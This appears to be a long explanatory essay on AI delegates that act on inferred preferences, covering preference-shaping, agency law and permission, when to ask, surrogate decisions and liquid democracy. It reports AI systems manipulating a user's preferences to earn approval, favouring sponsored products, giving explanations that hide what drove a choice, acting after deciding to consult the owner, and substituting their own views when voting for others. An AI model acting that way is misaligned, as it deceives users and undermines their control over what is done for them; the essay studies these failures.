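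It isn't clear how large such effects would be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes mixed evidence on whether personalization makes AI more persuasive, with some studies finding gains of about three percentage points and others finding little or nothing. But a delegate that fills the basket could have these effects without persuading anyone, by making one option slightly easier to accept every week.

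Learning continuously from feedback doesn't remove the problem. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) describes an agent that asks about ambiguous requests before it acts, then uses feedback to keep its memory of the user's preferences current. The design is sensible, but such an agent should also record what it suggested. Otherwise it could mistake the effect of its own defaults for a change in what Mara wants.

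### Planning around preferences that can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem formally. A standard planning model contains states of the world, actions, the probabilities of what follows each action, and a fixed reward function. The paper adds θ, the person's cognitive state, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ, and each θ has its own reward function, so the same event can earn a different reward after the person changes than it did before.

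In one of their examples, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. Showing him one scores −100 by his present preferences, but it also turns him into a believer, who scores each further one at +100. A system that adds up Bob's satisfaction at each step, judged by his preferences at the time, loses 100 at the first step, breaks even at the second, and comes out ahead from the third. No policy is best for both the original Bob and the converted one, because the first wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories and the second wants it always to.

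Carroll and colleagues compare eight goals that a designer might give such a system:

| What the system aims for | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction at each moment, by the person's preferences at that moment | It can pay to make the person easier to please |
| The best history by the person's final preferences | Any influence is fine if the person ends up approving |
| The best history by the person's initial preferences | The system resists legitimate changes of mind |
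| The best history by the preferences the person would have developed without the system | It gives up on helping the person develop further and may still influence them |
| Satisfaction at each moment, provided the person's preferences develop as they would have without the system | Often only doing nothing qualifies |
| Satisfaction at the next step only | Clickbait can still win |
| The best history by one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | The designer has to decide which set that is |
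| A result at least as good as inaction by every set of preferences the person could come to have | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

The last goal resembles Bernheim and Rangel's P*, with possible selves in place of choice settings. A policy π qualifies only if its expected score under every reachable θ is at least as high as the score for doing nothing. The system picks a qualifying policy that it can't improve for one self without making it worse for another. Correcting the house number on Mara's order would probably pass, but encouraging her to like ramen would fail if any of her possible selves would object.

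These examples are small and invented, so they prove that each goal can fail but not how often it would. They also assume that the designer knows how the person's preferences would develop with and without the system. A real delegate would have to estimate that, which makes its task harder.

### Approval that the delegate helped produce

It is tempting to let the person decide afterward. Kanwal and Tran include this idea among several limits on what a system may do. Their reflective endorsement constraint is

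D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Here τ is the whole history, θ_T is the person's preferences at the end of it, and D measures how dissatisfied they then are with that history. D is high if they would prefer some readily available change to it. The designer chooses how much dissatisfaction, ε, to tolerate.

This constraint would catch a delegate whose choices Mara comes to regret. But the delegate may have partly shaped θ_T itself. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Because its training rewards her future satisfaction, the assistant soothes her worries about her health and then helps her eat badly. Alice ends up satisfied and endorses the result, so the constraint alone would not catch this, even though the result would have horrified her at the start.

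Kanwal and Tran therefore also limit influence. They compare the person's expected preferences under the system with those under a baseline, and they cap both the gap at any moment and the sum of the gaps over time. Suppose that Mara would pick ramen from a plain menu 50% of the time without a delegate, and 56% of the time with one. A cap of five percentage points would rule out the delegate even if she were delighted with it. Kanwal and Tran let the designer choose the size of the caps, the way to measure the gap and the baseline. Doing nothing is a poor baseline for someone with an addiction, because the caps would then limit how much the delegate could help the person change the habit.

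Evidence suggests that user approval is a much better signal of some failures than of others. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, along with a separate set that users had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, value judgments or actions. Ratings were also above average where users had visibly adopted false beliefs with Claude's encouragement, and most of these users expressed no regret. But users who had sent partners or relatives messages drafted by Claude often regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me", and ratings for cases like theirs were well below average.

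The low ratings partly result from how the researchers identified those cases, since they relied in part on expressions of regret. They also saw only single conversations, so they would have missed any later regret. The contrast still makes sense, because a person who still knows their own voice can recognize that a message wasn't written in it, while someone whose beliefs have changed has to judge the change by the new beliefs.

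Even without manipulation, a person's approval can fail to show whether a delegate served them well. Thaler and Sunstein proposed testing nudges by whether they make people better off, as judged by themselves. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, argue that this test has no single answer for life-changing experiences, because people might be happy with their choice either way. If a delegate helps someone decide whether to move abroad, that person may come to endorse whichever choice they make.

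Later approval should therefore count only to the extent that it would have been less likely if the delegate had acted differently. If Mara would be equally pleased after a year of dumplings, her pleasure with the ramen is no evidence that the delegate chose well. Her approval deserves far more weight if she also asked for the change beforehand, like someone who tells a delegate in January to help them like vegetables and is glad of it in June. Requiring approval both before and after excludes some good changes that people can't appreciate in advance, but a delegate has little justification for starting those on its own.

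### Feasible, aligned and consistent recommendations

A delegate can also misread the menu and still have a high match rate. In *Choice via AI*, Kops and Tsakas (2026) model an agent that receives a menu S, interprets it as a possibly different menu I(S), and recommends whatever it ranks highest in I(S). They assume only that if one menu contains another, the agent's interpretation of the first contains its interpretation of the second.

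Good recommendations alone don't prove that an agent has good preferences. An agent that recommends salad whenever it is on the menu and pizza otherwise would match Mara's morning choices on every menu with at least two dishes. But because it never recommends soup, nobody can tell from its recommendations where it ranks soup. It may rank soup first but fail to notice it on the menu, in which case an update that improved its reading would lead it to bring her soup every day.

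Kops and Tsakas add two conditions. Under double monotonicity, the agent's interpretation of one menu contains its interpretation of another only if the first menu contains the second. An observer can then recover the agent's whole ranking from its recommendations and compare it with the person's. But the agent may still mix up the options. Suppose it shares Mara's morning ranking of salad, pizza, soup, but reads salad as pizza, pizza as soup and soup as salad. Asked to choose between pizza and soup, it recommends salad, which isn't available.

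Idempotence rules this out by requiring that interpreting a menu a second time changes nothing further. Together, the two conditions imply that I(S) = S. The agent's recommendations are then feasible, because it recommends only available options, and consistent, because they satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference. They are also aligned if the agent's ranking agrees with the person's.

An easy test is to offer the agent menus with only one dish. If the only dish is soup, the agent that overlooks soup recommends pizza, and the agent that mixes up the dishes recommends salad. A tester should check whether the recommended dish is on the menu separately from whether the recommendations are consistent, because an agent that recommends pizza from every menu, even menus without pizza, never breaks the weak axiom as Kops and Tsakas write it.

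Alignment is harder to check in Mara's case because she has no single ranking of salad and pizza to compare with the agent's. A tester can check only that the agent ranks soup last. An agent can also be perfectly consistent and still steer a user, for example by always recommending the most expensive flight the user can afford.

### Checks for steering and for reshaping

To detect steering, a tester can run the same flight request with the person's real profile, with no profile, and with a profile that reverses every clue to their wealth. Each version needs several runs because a model's answers vary. If the request has a measurable goal, such as the lowest price, all versions should produce the same result, and a persistent difference is a fault. If the request is open-ended, a difference may be legitimate, but the delegate should be able to cite something the person has said or chosen about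 flights to justify it.

Some steering is easy to prevent. For example, an ordinary program can sort 200 flights by price without seeing anyone's email. When the delegate recommends a more expensive option, it should show the cheapest suitable one beside it, with the price difference and the reason for the recommendation.

To detect reshaping, the delegate can use the defaults and suggestions recorded in Mara's log. It should treat an accepted default as much weaker evidence than a dish she searched for. It should also change its defaults now and then, and sometimes show her a plain menu in random order. Orders from before she had a delegate are also useful for comparison, although her tastes would have changed somewhat even without one. When it asks whether she is happy with its choices, it should show her the alternatives, and it should ask when it isn't trying to complete an order.

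These checks work better for large effects than for small ones. Even if Mara chose between ramen and dumplings 300 times a year, showing her a plain menu one time in ten would give only 30 observations. If she picked ramen in half of them, the margin of error would be about 18 points. That is precise enough to show that the 80% in her log was mostly due to the default. Narrowing the margin to six points would take about 270 plain menus, or nearly all her orders for the year. A provider that wants to find small shifts will have to compare large groups of users with different defaults.

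## Setting the delegate's authority and deciding when it must ask

A delegate could pass all of those checks and still have no right to order Mara's dinner. If accurate prediction were enough, anyone who had watched her closely for long enough could spend her money. A friend who knows exactly what she would accept for her old bicycle still needs her permission to sell it at that price. She may want to wait a month, or to decide for herself what happens to her things.

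If the delegate predicts Mara's permission instead of asking for it, she loses her chance to say no and hasn't accepted responsibility for what follows, even if the delegate is 95% sure that she would say yes. Predicted permission is also easy to abuse. *Legitimate Deliberation*, an online essay on when people could trust an AI's reasoning, warns that a system searching for whatever people are most likely to endorse will probably exploit a weakness in how they judge. For example, of a thousand possible orders, the one Mara is most likely to approve may be the one whose description best hides the delivery fee.

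### What counts as permission

Lawyers have long dealt with a similar problem, because brokers and employees also act for people who aren't present. According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, an agent has actual authority if it reasonably believes, "in accordance with the principal's manifestations to the agent", that the principal wants it to act. A manifestation is anything the principal says or does that expresses such a wish. An agent that correctly guesses the principal's wishes from other evidence doesn't have actual authority.

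Mara's order log doesn't meet it either. When she ordered pizza, she was telling a restaurant what to cook that night, not telling any software to order the next one.

The log becomes useful once Mara has given the delegate a task. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, describe an assistant told only to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant pays FedEx $150, although UPS would have charged $100 and the postal service $75. This was probably within the assistant's authority, because a reasonable person in the same position could have understood the instruction that way. Likewise, if Mara tells her delegate to book a flight to Lisbon, it can infer from her past trips that she wants an aisle seat, but the log wouldn't entitle it to book the trip if she hadn't asked.

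A regular practice can also imply authority, but that authority can be narrow. In a Nebraska case reprinted in Open Casebook's *Agency Law*, Frank Koricic had signed medical forms for his elderly mother for years, always with her agreement. When she entered a nursing home in 2005, he signed the admission papers without reading them or discussing them with her. One of them sent any future dispute to private arbitration, which meant giving up her right to a jury trial. The trial court held that his past practice gave him authority to sign it. The higher court disagreed because she had authorized him to sign whatever admission required, and the arbitration agreement was optional.

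AI delegates will constantly run into this problem because checkout pages combine purchases with other terms. If Mara has knowingly accepted 50 identical grocery orders, she may have authorized the 51st, but not a subscription or a waiver of her right to sue. The match rate can't show whether she authorized those terms. She would probably have ticked the box accepting them without reading it, so a delegate that ticks it for her is predicting her correctly.

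Under the Restatement, a principal's consent to an agent's conflict of interest counts only if the agent discloses the important facts and the consent covers a specific transaction or type of transaction. A broad instruction such as "buy whatever you think best" therefore wouldn't allow the delegate's provider to take a secret commission from a coffee brand. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* (Cheong, Hua and colleagues) cites a test of 23 language models in which most of the models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents.

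Inference matters more for ending authority than for creating it. Under the Restatement, authority ends when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. If Mara's calendar shows that she is in the hospital, her delegate should pause her weekly vegetable box, even though she never told it to. But it would need her permission to start one, no matter how strong the evidence that she would like it. A designer can build in the same asymmetry by letting inferred preferences stop or reduce an action but never expand what the delegate may do.

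None of this is settled law for software. Desai and Riedl argue against applying agency law directly to AI and instead treat it as a list of harms for engineers to prevent. Cheong and colleagues point out that agency law assumes one principal and one agent, but a model's trainer, its host and the app's developer all shape what an AI delegate does.

New legislation might require clearer permission. A US proposal, the AI AGENT Act, would require large online platforms to give people's software agents access. Its June 2026 draft covers only an agent that is "expressly authorized by a user" (quoted in DLA Piper, 2026), so years of accepted orders wouldn't be enough to authorize one. The *AI AGENT Act Discussion Draft* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) also calls for an easy way to revoke permission. Warner has since turned the draft into a bill, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

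### Approval afterward, silence and continued use

If the delegate acts without authority, Mara can still ratify what it did, which gives the act the same legal effect as if she had authorized it from the start. Deborah DeMott, the law professor who led the drafting of the Restatement, explains in *Ratification* that the principal must know all the material facts and that her approval must identify the conduct she is approving. Authority given in advance can be much more general.

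In DeMott's example, a lawyer settled an injured client's claim for $25,000 without permission and disappeared with the money. The client recovered $25,000 from a fund that compensates victims of dishonest lawyers. The insurer argued that the client had ratified the settlement by keeping this money, but the court held that his actions didn't clearly ratify it. By the same reasoning, Mara wouldn't be approving a purchase if she accepted compensation for it from the delegate's provider. Pressing a monthly "approve all activity" button wouldn't count as approval either, unless she knew what the activity was.

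Silence is harder to interpret. DeMott writes that a principal does not consent merely by saying nothing when she learns of an unauthorized act. But past dealings may give her reason to know that the other side will take her silence as consent. A Texas court considering authority in *Panamerican Operating, Inc. v. Maud Smith Estate* quoted the Restatement's view that silence can count as consent when a reasonable person would have objected.

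Knowingly accepting the benefit of an unauthorized obligation also counts as tacit ratification under the Louisiana State Legislature's *Ratification* (1984), an article of the state's civil code. The Ninth Circuit's *Ratification*, a model jury instruction, seems stricter because it requires "a conscious and affirmative decision" made with full knowledge.

Suppose Mara knows that her delegate ordered Tuesday's salad without permission, and she eats it although she could have returned it for free. Louisiana's rule would probably treat the order as ratified, but not if she thought a neighbor had sent the salad. The delegate shouldn't conclude in either case that it may order another, because people eat food that is already on the table even when they wouldn't have ordered it.

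Continued use of the delegate is even weaker evidence. Keeping an app for a month suggests that Mara finds it useful overall, but not that she knows about a particular purchase. The evidence would be stronger if the delegate reported every coffee order to her each Friday and she read the reports for months without objecting. The Restatement treats a principal's knowing acceptance of earlier acts as relevant to whether the agent could reasonably expect permission for similar ones. Even then, asking Mara directly would give the delegate better evidence than her silence.

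Courts sometimes treat a principal's silence as approval because the rules also protect sellers. DeMott compares the power to ratify to a financial option. If a delegate buys concert tickets without permission, Mara could wait, then keep them if the resale price rises or disown them if it falls, leaving the seller with the loss. To prevent this, a court might make her pay for the tickets. That ruling would be about fairness to the seller and wouldn't show that the delegate had treated Mara legitimately.

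### Five conditions for legitimate delegation

Legal authority is only part of what a person might reasonably demand. Mateescu (2026), in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, proposes five conditions and gives questions that an auditor could ask about each. They come from research on organizations and automation, and nobody appears to have tested them on users yet. Each of them asks something extra of a delegate that acts on inferred preferences:

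| Condition | Mateescu's question | Extra demand when preferences are inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization | Can users determine what they delegate and change it? | Watching the user grants no new powers |
| Bounded scope | Does the delegated authority have clear limits? | Limits hold however confident the delegate is |
| Intelligible oversight | Can users reconstruct what the system did and why? | The record shows the evidence behind each inference |
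| Contestability | Can users interrupt, revise or reverse actions? | Users can correct the inference as well as the action |
| Preserved human capacities | Can users still supervise, understand and judge? | Users keep making some of the choices themselves |

Mateescu is as strict about authorization as the draft bill, holding that delegation can't legitimately arise from passive use of a system or from accepting generic terms. A preference that a delegate infers from Mara's clicks comes from passive use, so the delegate can use it to guide a task she has authorized but can't treat it as authorization.

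An AI delegate's scope needs firmer limits than a human assistant's. A cook Mara hires wouldn't start voting for her, but a model that has read her messages can predict her preferences about anything, including who should next chair the cooperative. A rule that lets the delegate act whenever it is at least 90% sure would therefore let it into new areas as soon as its confidence there reached that level. Limits on amounts, shops and types of decision avoid this problem.

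*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical reason to keep a delegate's authority narrow. It proves that handing over every possible decision is rational only if the principal would come to share the agent's preferences after learning what it believes and values. Delegating one kind of decision requires much less agreement, provided the agent is sufficiently better informed than the principal.

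In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or leave it closed and get nothing. If she decides for herself, she does best by always opening it, which gives her 2 on average. Bob would learn one amount that isn't in the box before deciding. If he shared her values, letting him decide would raise her average to 2.33. But half the time he values opening the box at 4 more than she does, and the other half at 3 less. This lowers her average to about 1.92, so she should decide for herself. If he undervalued opening by 1 instead of 3, her average would be about 2.17, and she should let him decide.

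Intelligible oversight is difficult because a language model's explanation of its choice may not describe how it made the choice. Cheong and colleagues cite experiments in which models gave plausible reasons but never mentioned the feature that had influenced their choices. The delegate's software should therefore save facts separately from the explanation, such as the permission it used, the menu and the past choices it retrieved. Mara can then check a claim like "You chose an aisle seat on nine of your last ten flights."

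A user needs to be able to correct the preference the delegate inferred as well as cancel the action it took. If she cancels a pizza but the delegate's record still says she wants one, it will order another tomorrow. Votes need a different safeguard because a member usually can't take one back after the poll closes. The delegate could announce how it intends to vote a few days before then.

The condition about human capacities is the least precise. Mateescu worries that people who delegate continuously will lose the practice they need to supervise, and cites a survey of 666 people in which frequent AI users did worse on critical thinking. That survey can't show which caused which, and it didn't study delegation. Losing practice matters little for routine purchases like detergent. It matters more for voting, where a member who hasn't thought about the budget in three years can hardly tell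 whether her delegate represents her. It also affects the quality of the data, since a delegate that makes all of Mara's choices eventually has no recent choices of her own to learn from.

### Mirroring a person's views or judging their interests

Permission to vote on someone's behalf leaves open how the delegate should vote. The delegate could mirror the person, voting as she would have voted, or act as a trustee, voting for whatever it judges to be in her interest. In 1774 Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol that a representative owes them his judgment and betrays them if he sacrifices it to their opinion. They could vote him out if they disliked his judgment, and he gave up the seat in 1780 when he saw that he would lose. Mara could dismiss her delegate too, but only if she noticed what it was doing.

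*From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches. The researchers had GPT-4o write biographies for 100 invented Americans, then had GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku vote on policies on their behalf. Some policies were contested, such as a higher minimum wage, while others concerned five topics on which experts largely agree, such as vaccination and cutting carbon emissions.

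To mirror a voter, the model read the biography and predicted the vote. As a trustee, it scored how well the person would do under "yes" and under "no", from 0 to 100. In one version it did so for each of the next six five-year periods, and a formula added up the scores:

U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

The trustee votes for the option with the higher total score, where α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future periods count. Suppose there are six periods, and "yes" scores 40 in the first and 60 in each later one, while "no" always scores 50. If α is 1, "yes" wins by 340 to 300. If α is 0.5, "no" wins by about 98.4 to 98.1. The vote can therefore depend on α, even though nobody asked the voter what α should be.

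Fulay and colleagues also asked each model how it would vote without a voter to represent. On contested policies, these default votes leaned liberal. When Claude Sonnet mirrored the voters, 57% of its votes matched its default. When it acted as a trustee and gave most weight to the long term, 72% did. For GPT-4o, the figure rose from 63% to 83%. With the same voters, average support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%.

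The shift was very uneven across groups:

| Voter profiles | Votes matching the model's default when mirroring | Votes matching it as a long-term trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Republican | 19% | 62% |
| Independent | 78% | 81% |
| Democratic | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

*These figures cover contested policies only.*

Trustees also moved closer to expert opinion on the topics where experts agree. Support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%, and Republican profiles' agreement with the experts rose from 68% to 87%. Fulay and colleagues see this as a benefit to weigh against the bias. But every model's default already matched the experts on these topics, so moving toward the experts also meant moving toward the model's own opinion. The experiment can't show that the trustees reasoned well about anyone's interests,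 and the results on contested policies suggest that they mostly voted as they would have for themselves.

The voters were invented, so nobody could check whether the mirrored votes were accurate or whether real people would have welcomed the trustee's votes. The models are also old now, and newer ones may lean differently, so a designer would have to repeat the test on the model in use, which takes fairly little work.

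For a personal delegate, mirroring seems the better default. Suppose Mara would vote against a heat pump because of the upfront cost, but the delegate calculates that it would save her money over 20 years. The delegate should tell her so before the vote and then vote as she decides. This gives her most of what a trustee could offer. She might still want a trustee for technical questions, much as people let a fund manager pick their shares. She would then have to choose it knowingly, for named topics, after seeing some votes where it would have disagreed with her.

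### What a question is worth

Even within the range that Mara has authorized, the delegate has to decide when to interrupt her. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell studied a version of this problem in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). A robot can act, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide whether to switch it off. The human knows what the act is worth to them, U, but the robot doesn't. If the robot decides alone, it can get either the expected value of acting, E[U], or the zero that comes from doing nothing. If it waits, a rational human allows the act only when U is positive. Waiting is therefore at least as good:

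E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Suppose a delegate is considering a nonrefundable booking. With probability 0.7 the principal wants it, and it is worth +10 to her. With probability 0.3 she doesn't, and it is worth −20.

Acting without asking: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1

Asking first: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

Asking someone who answers wrongly one time in ten: 0.9 × 7 − 0.1 × 0.3 × 20 = 5.7

Asking adds 6 because she stops every bad booking. If she instead rejects a tenth of the good bookings and approves a tenth of the bad ones by mistake, asking still adds 4.7.

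Questions also take attention, and this sets a threshold. Let p be the probability that she wants the booking and c the cost of interrupting her, on the same scale. If her answers are always right, asking beats acting when 20(1 − p) is greater than c, and it beats doing nothing when 10p is greater than c. The same calculation with occasional wrong answers gives a narrower range:

| Cost of asking | Wrong answers | Ask when the probability that she wants it is |
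|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 10% to 95% |
| 1 | One in ten | 27% to 89% |
| 3 | None | 30% to 85% |
| 3 | One in ten | 45% to 79% |

The delegate should do nothing below each range and act above it. When the stakes are low, the range disappears. For example, if a bag of coffee is worth +1 when she wants it and −2 when she doesn't, and each question counts as −1, asking is never worthwhile. This supports Buterin's idea of asking only about important matters. But this calculation covers only one order. An answer that settles the next 20 coffee orders is worth more, so a delegate should count future uses too.

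The calculation can't establish the delegate's authority, which has to be decided first. Under the first row, the delegate should act at 96%, but if Mara never let it make bookings, it still has to ask. The model also assumes that she has a settled view of what the booking is worth to her, which may not be true of choices that vary with the hour, such as her pizza order.

Asking too often has a drawback that the table leaves out. Someone who gets 40 questions a day may start approving everything. The delegate then makes the same bookings it would have made without asking, and the user has spent time answering. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, providers use confirmation prompts partly to reduce the chance that a mistake voids a transaction. A prompt can serve that purpose even if the user no longer reads it.

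Overconfidence does more damage than underconfidence. Suppose the true probability is 70%, but the delegate believes it is 97%. It values a question at 0.03 × 20, or 0.6, which is less than the penalty of 1 for asking, so it acts and gets an average of 1. If it had asked, it would have averaged 6 after the penalty. If instead the true probability is 97% and the delegate believes it is 70%, it asks needlessly and loses only 0.4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that, in the extreme case, a robot that is certain about U has no reason to wait for a human who might err.

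Cheong and colleagues cite several studies in which language models expressed high confidence in wrong answers. A delegate that relies on its own stated confidence would therefore ask too rarely. It would also be slow to discover the problem, because it gets no feedback on the decisions it doesn't ask about. The remedy is to ask about a small random sample of its high-confidence decisions. If Mara rejects 6 of 20 decisions that it rated at 97%, it should treat that rating as closer to 70%.

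A model may fail to ask even after determining that it should. Cheong and colleagues describe an agent that determined it should consult its owner before carrying out a stranger's request, then carried it out anyway. The payment software should therefore enforce the most important limits by refusing any booking above a set price until Mara confirms it.

### People who cannot answer

Sometimes the principal can't answer at all. Under the Restatement, permanent loss of mental capacity normally ends an agent's authority once the agent knows about it. A person can sign a document beforehand that keeps the authority in force or makes it begin at that point. Doctors rely on such documents, and usually on relatives when there isn't one. They commonly ask these surrogates to choose what the patient would have chosen, so surrogates are people predicting someone else's preferences, and researchers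 can measure how often their predictions match the patient's own choices.

*The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviews 16 studies in which patients said which treatments they would want in hypothetical illnesses and their surrogates tried to predict the answers. Across 19,526 comparisons, the surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates whom the patients had chosen were no more accurate than others, and earlier conversations about treatment didn't help.

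Written instructions also did not help surrogates in a randomized trial with 401 older outpatients, where surrogates predicted patients' wishes no better after seeing or discussing the instructions (Ditto and colleagues, 2001). Smucker and colleagues (2000) found that assuming each patient wanted what most patients wanted worked as well as asking the surrogate.

If a simple average can predict a patient's treatment choices as well as a spouse can, a statistical model might do better. In 2014, Rid and Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, which would use survey answers about treatment from people who resemble the patient in age, sex and other respects. Earp and colleagues (2024) proposed a personalized version, a language model trained on material such as the patient's own writing and medical records. This closely resembles the AI delegate that learns about Mara from her messages.

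Critics object that a correct prediction may still fail to respect the patient's autonomy. The philosopher Stephen John asks whether a predictor sorts people by characteristics they would consider relevant to their own choice. A woman who would decide about dialysis on religious grounds could reasonably resent a decision based on her age and postcode, even if it matched the one she would have made. Nathaniel Sharadin compares relying on such predictions to convicting someone purely on statistics about a group, and suggests that people who object to this in court should also object to it in medicine.

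Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler (2022) defend the predictor against such objections. A patient may care more about getting the right treatment than about how someone chose it, and relatives use guesswork too. The personalized version partly answers John's objection because it can use the patient's own reasons. But it may have little relevant evidence if she never wrote about serious illness, and what she wrote while healthy might not reflect what she would want on a ventilator.

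Tests so far haven't settled whether language models would predict patients' choices better than relatives do. Nolan and colleagues (2024) gave models 50 invented emergencies, along with statements of the patients' values. Three experts rated the models' recommendations 3.92 out of 5 for medical plausibility and 3.58 for reflecting the patient's values. Ratings were highest when the values came as a short free-text narrative. The study had no real patients, so it couldn't measure how often the models matched a patient's own choice, the measure on which surrogates scored 68%.

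Even a much more accurate predictor wouldn't automatically have the right to decide. Puchalski and colleagues (2000) asked two groups of hospitalized patients whether, if they lost capacity, doctors should follow their stated wishes about resuscitation or let their family and physician decide. In the two groups, 71% and 78% preferred to leave the decision to family and physician. Many people evidently trust their relatives for reasons other than accuracy. Others would rather have their stated wishes followed, and a designer can learn which a person prefers only by asking while the person can still answer. Mara could sign a document now giving her sister the authority to decide, requiring the delegate to show her sister everything Mara has said about treatment, and barring the delegate from consenting to anything itself.

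## Tracing delegation chains and limiting voting weight

Anyone who receives a permission may want to pass it on. If Mara's sister is too busy to make a medical decision, she might ask a cousin to make it, and Mara would then depend on somebody she never chose. Members of a liquid democracy routinely pass on votes this way. Votes are easier to trace than other permissions because anyone can count them.

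### Following six votes

To follow them, draw a dot for each member and an arrow from each member to the delegate they have named. The drawing is a delegation graph. Next, erase the arrow leaving anyone who votes in person, since that member doesn't need a delegate this time. Gölz, Kahng and colleagues (2018), in *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy*, define the weight of each member n as

w(n) = 1 + the sum of the weights w(m) of all members m whose arrows point to n

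The 1 is the member's own vote.

Brill, Colley and colleagues (2026), in *Cycles in Liquid Democracy*, give an example with six members, whom we can call Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dan, Eva and Finn. Ana names Ben, Ben names Chloe, and Chloe names Ana. Dan and Eva name each other, and Finn names nobody. If only Ana and Finn vote, the weights are:

w(Ben) = 1

w(Chloe) = 1 + w(Ben) = 2

w(Ana) = 1 + w(Chloe) = 3

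w(Finn) = 1

Ana casts three votes and Finn casts one. Dan and Eva delegate to each other, forming a cycle in which nobody votes. The formula would require Dan's weight to be one more than Eva's and Eva's to be one more than Dan's, which is impossible, so their two votes go uncounted.

Ana, Ben and Chloe also started out in a cycle, but none of their votes were lost because Ana voted. People sometimes form such cycles on purpose, as a backup. Ana votes in 80% of elections, Ben in 30% and Chloe in 20%. Without a delegate, Ben's vote would go uncounted 70% of the time. In the cycle, it goes uncounted only when none of the three votes, which happens about 11% of the time (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.8). Brill and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, members who each pick the best delegate for themselves will form cycles whenever their choices stabilize. Instead of banning cycles, which would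 remove this backup, a platform could warn the members of a cycle shortly before the poll closes that none of them has voted.

### The Pirate Party's heavy voters

The best-documented liquid democracy is the one Germany's Pirate Party ran on LiquidFeedback software. Members could delegate their votes on everything, on one policy area or on a single issue, and take them back at any time. Kling, Kunegis and colleagues (2015), in *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy*, analyzed 499,009 votes on 6,517 proposals from August 2010 to November 2013. Of 13,836 registered users, only 38 had ever voted with more than 100 delegations. According to Gölz and colleagues, *Der Spiegel* reported that one such member's "vote was like a decree", although he held no party office.

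To find out how much this weight mattered, Kling and colleagues measured how often a voter could have decided a result, given how everyone else voted, and how often the voter reversed it. Voters' ability to decide results grew roughly in proportion to their weight, but their use of that ability grew much more slowly. On average, powerful voters reversed about one in three of the results they could have reversed. If the party had ignored all delegated votes, 84.9% of results would have been the same.

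Heavy voters mostly sided with the majority and became more likely to approve proposals as they gained delegations. Kling and colleagues suspect social pressure, because votes were public and a heavy voter's "no" could defeat a proposal almost alone. They didn't test this explanation, and they warn that people may later use the power they now leave unused. Software doesn't feel social pressure, so a heavily weighted AI delegate would show this restraint only if its designer built it in.

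The heavy voters also kept proposals passing. Members who voted directly approved about 80% of proposals at first but fewer than half after voting on many issues. With their delegates' votes included, approval settled at about 70%, just above the two-thirds that proposals typically needed. Kling and colleagues call this a stabilizing effect. An experienced member who kept voting "no" might think inattentive members were outvoting attentive ones. Members argued over whether the system was democratic, and many stopped using it.

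### Concentration without chains

Voting power is also heavily concentrated in blockchain organizations, even without delegation chains. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, studied 48 large DAOs and found that delegates can't pass on the votes they receive.

*Fairness in Token Delegation* (Messias and Ide, 2025) found that a single delegate held half of all delegated power in ENS, which runs a naming system for Ethereum addresses. It took 13 delegates to reach half in Compound, a lending service, and 16 in Uniswap, an exchange. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (Strnad, 2025) cites an earlier sample in which fewer than ten holders or delegates had a majority in 17 of 21 DAOs.

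The delegation graphs look like collections of stars, each with many members delegating directly to one famous person. The most popular ENS delegate had 6,614 incoming delegations. Messias and Ide attribute this concentration partly to the websites where people choose delegates. These sites let users sort the list by voting power, which shows newcomers the delegates who already have the most.

Some of the concentration comes from wealth. In 39 of the 48 DAOs, ten token holders had more than half of the voting power. Delegation noticeably increased concentration in about a fifth of the DAOs, where the top ten delegates' combined power exceeded that of the top ten direct voters by more than 5%. The gap was largest in Gitcoin, at 19.5%. In about 40% of the DAOs that allow delegation, it made little difference. Most people there don't delegate to others. Of the 49,635 delegations in Uniswap's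 graph, 45,664 went from an address to itself, which is how holders there keep their own votes.

### Naming two delegates instead of one

Gölz and colleagues ask how much the heaviest voter's weight would fall if members named two people they trust and let the platform choose between them. They answer with a random model of a growing organization. It starts with one voter and adds members one at a time. Each newcomer delegates with probability d and otherwise votes. A newcomer who delegates names k earlier members at random, and the chance of naming member j is proportional to

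(1 + the number of times others have named j)^γ

A larger γ makes popular members more likely to attract further delegations. In the main proofs, γ is 0, so newcomers are equally likely to name any earlier member.

With one name each (k = 1), weight piles up even though nobody prefers popular delegates. Suppose that t members have joined and the first has a weight of S. The next member delegates with probability d and picks someone whose vote already goes to the first member with probability S/t. On average, then:

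Weight of the first member after t + 1 have joined = (1 + d/t) × weight after t have joined

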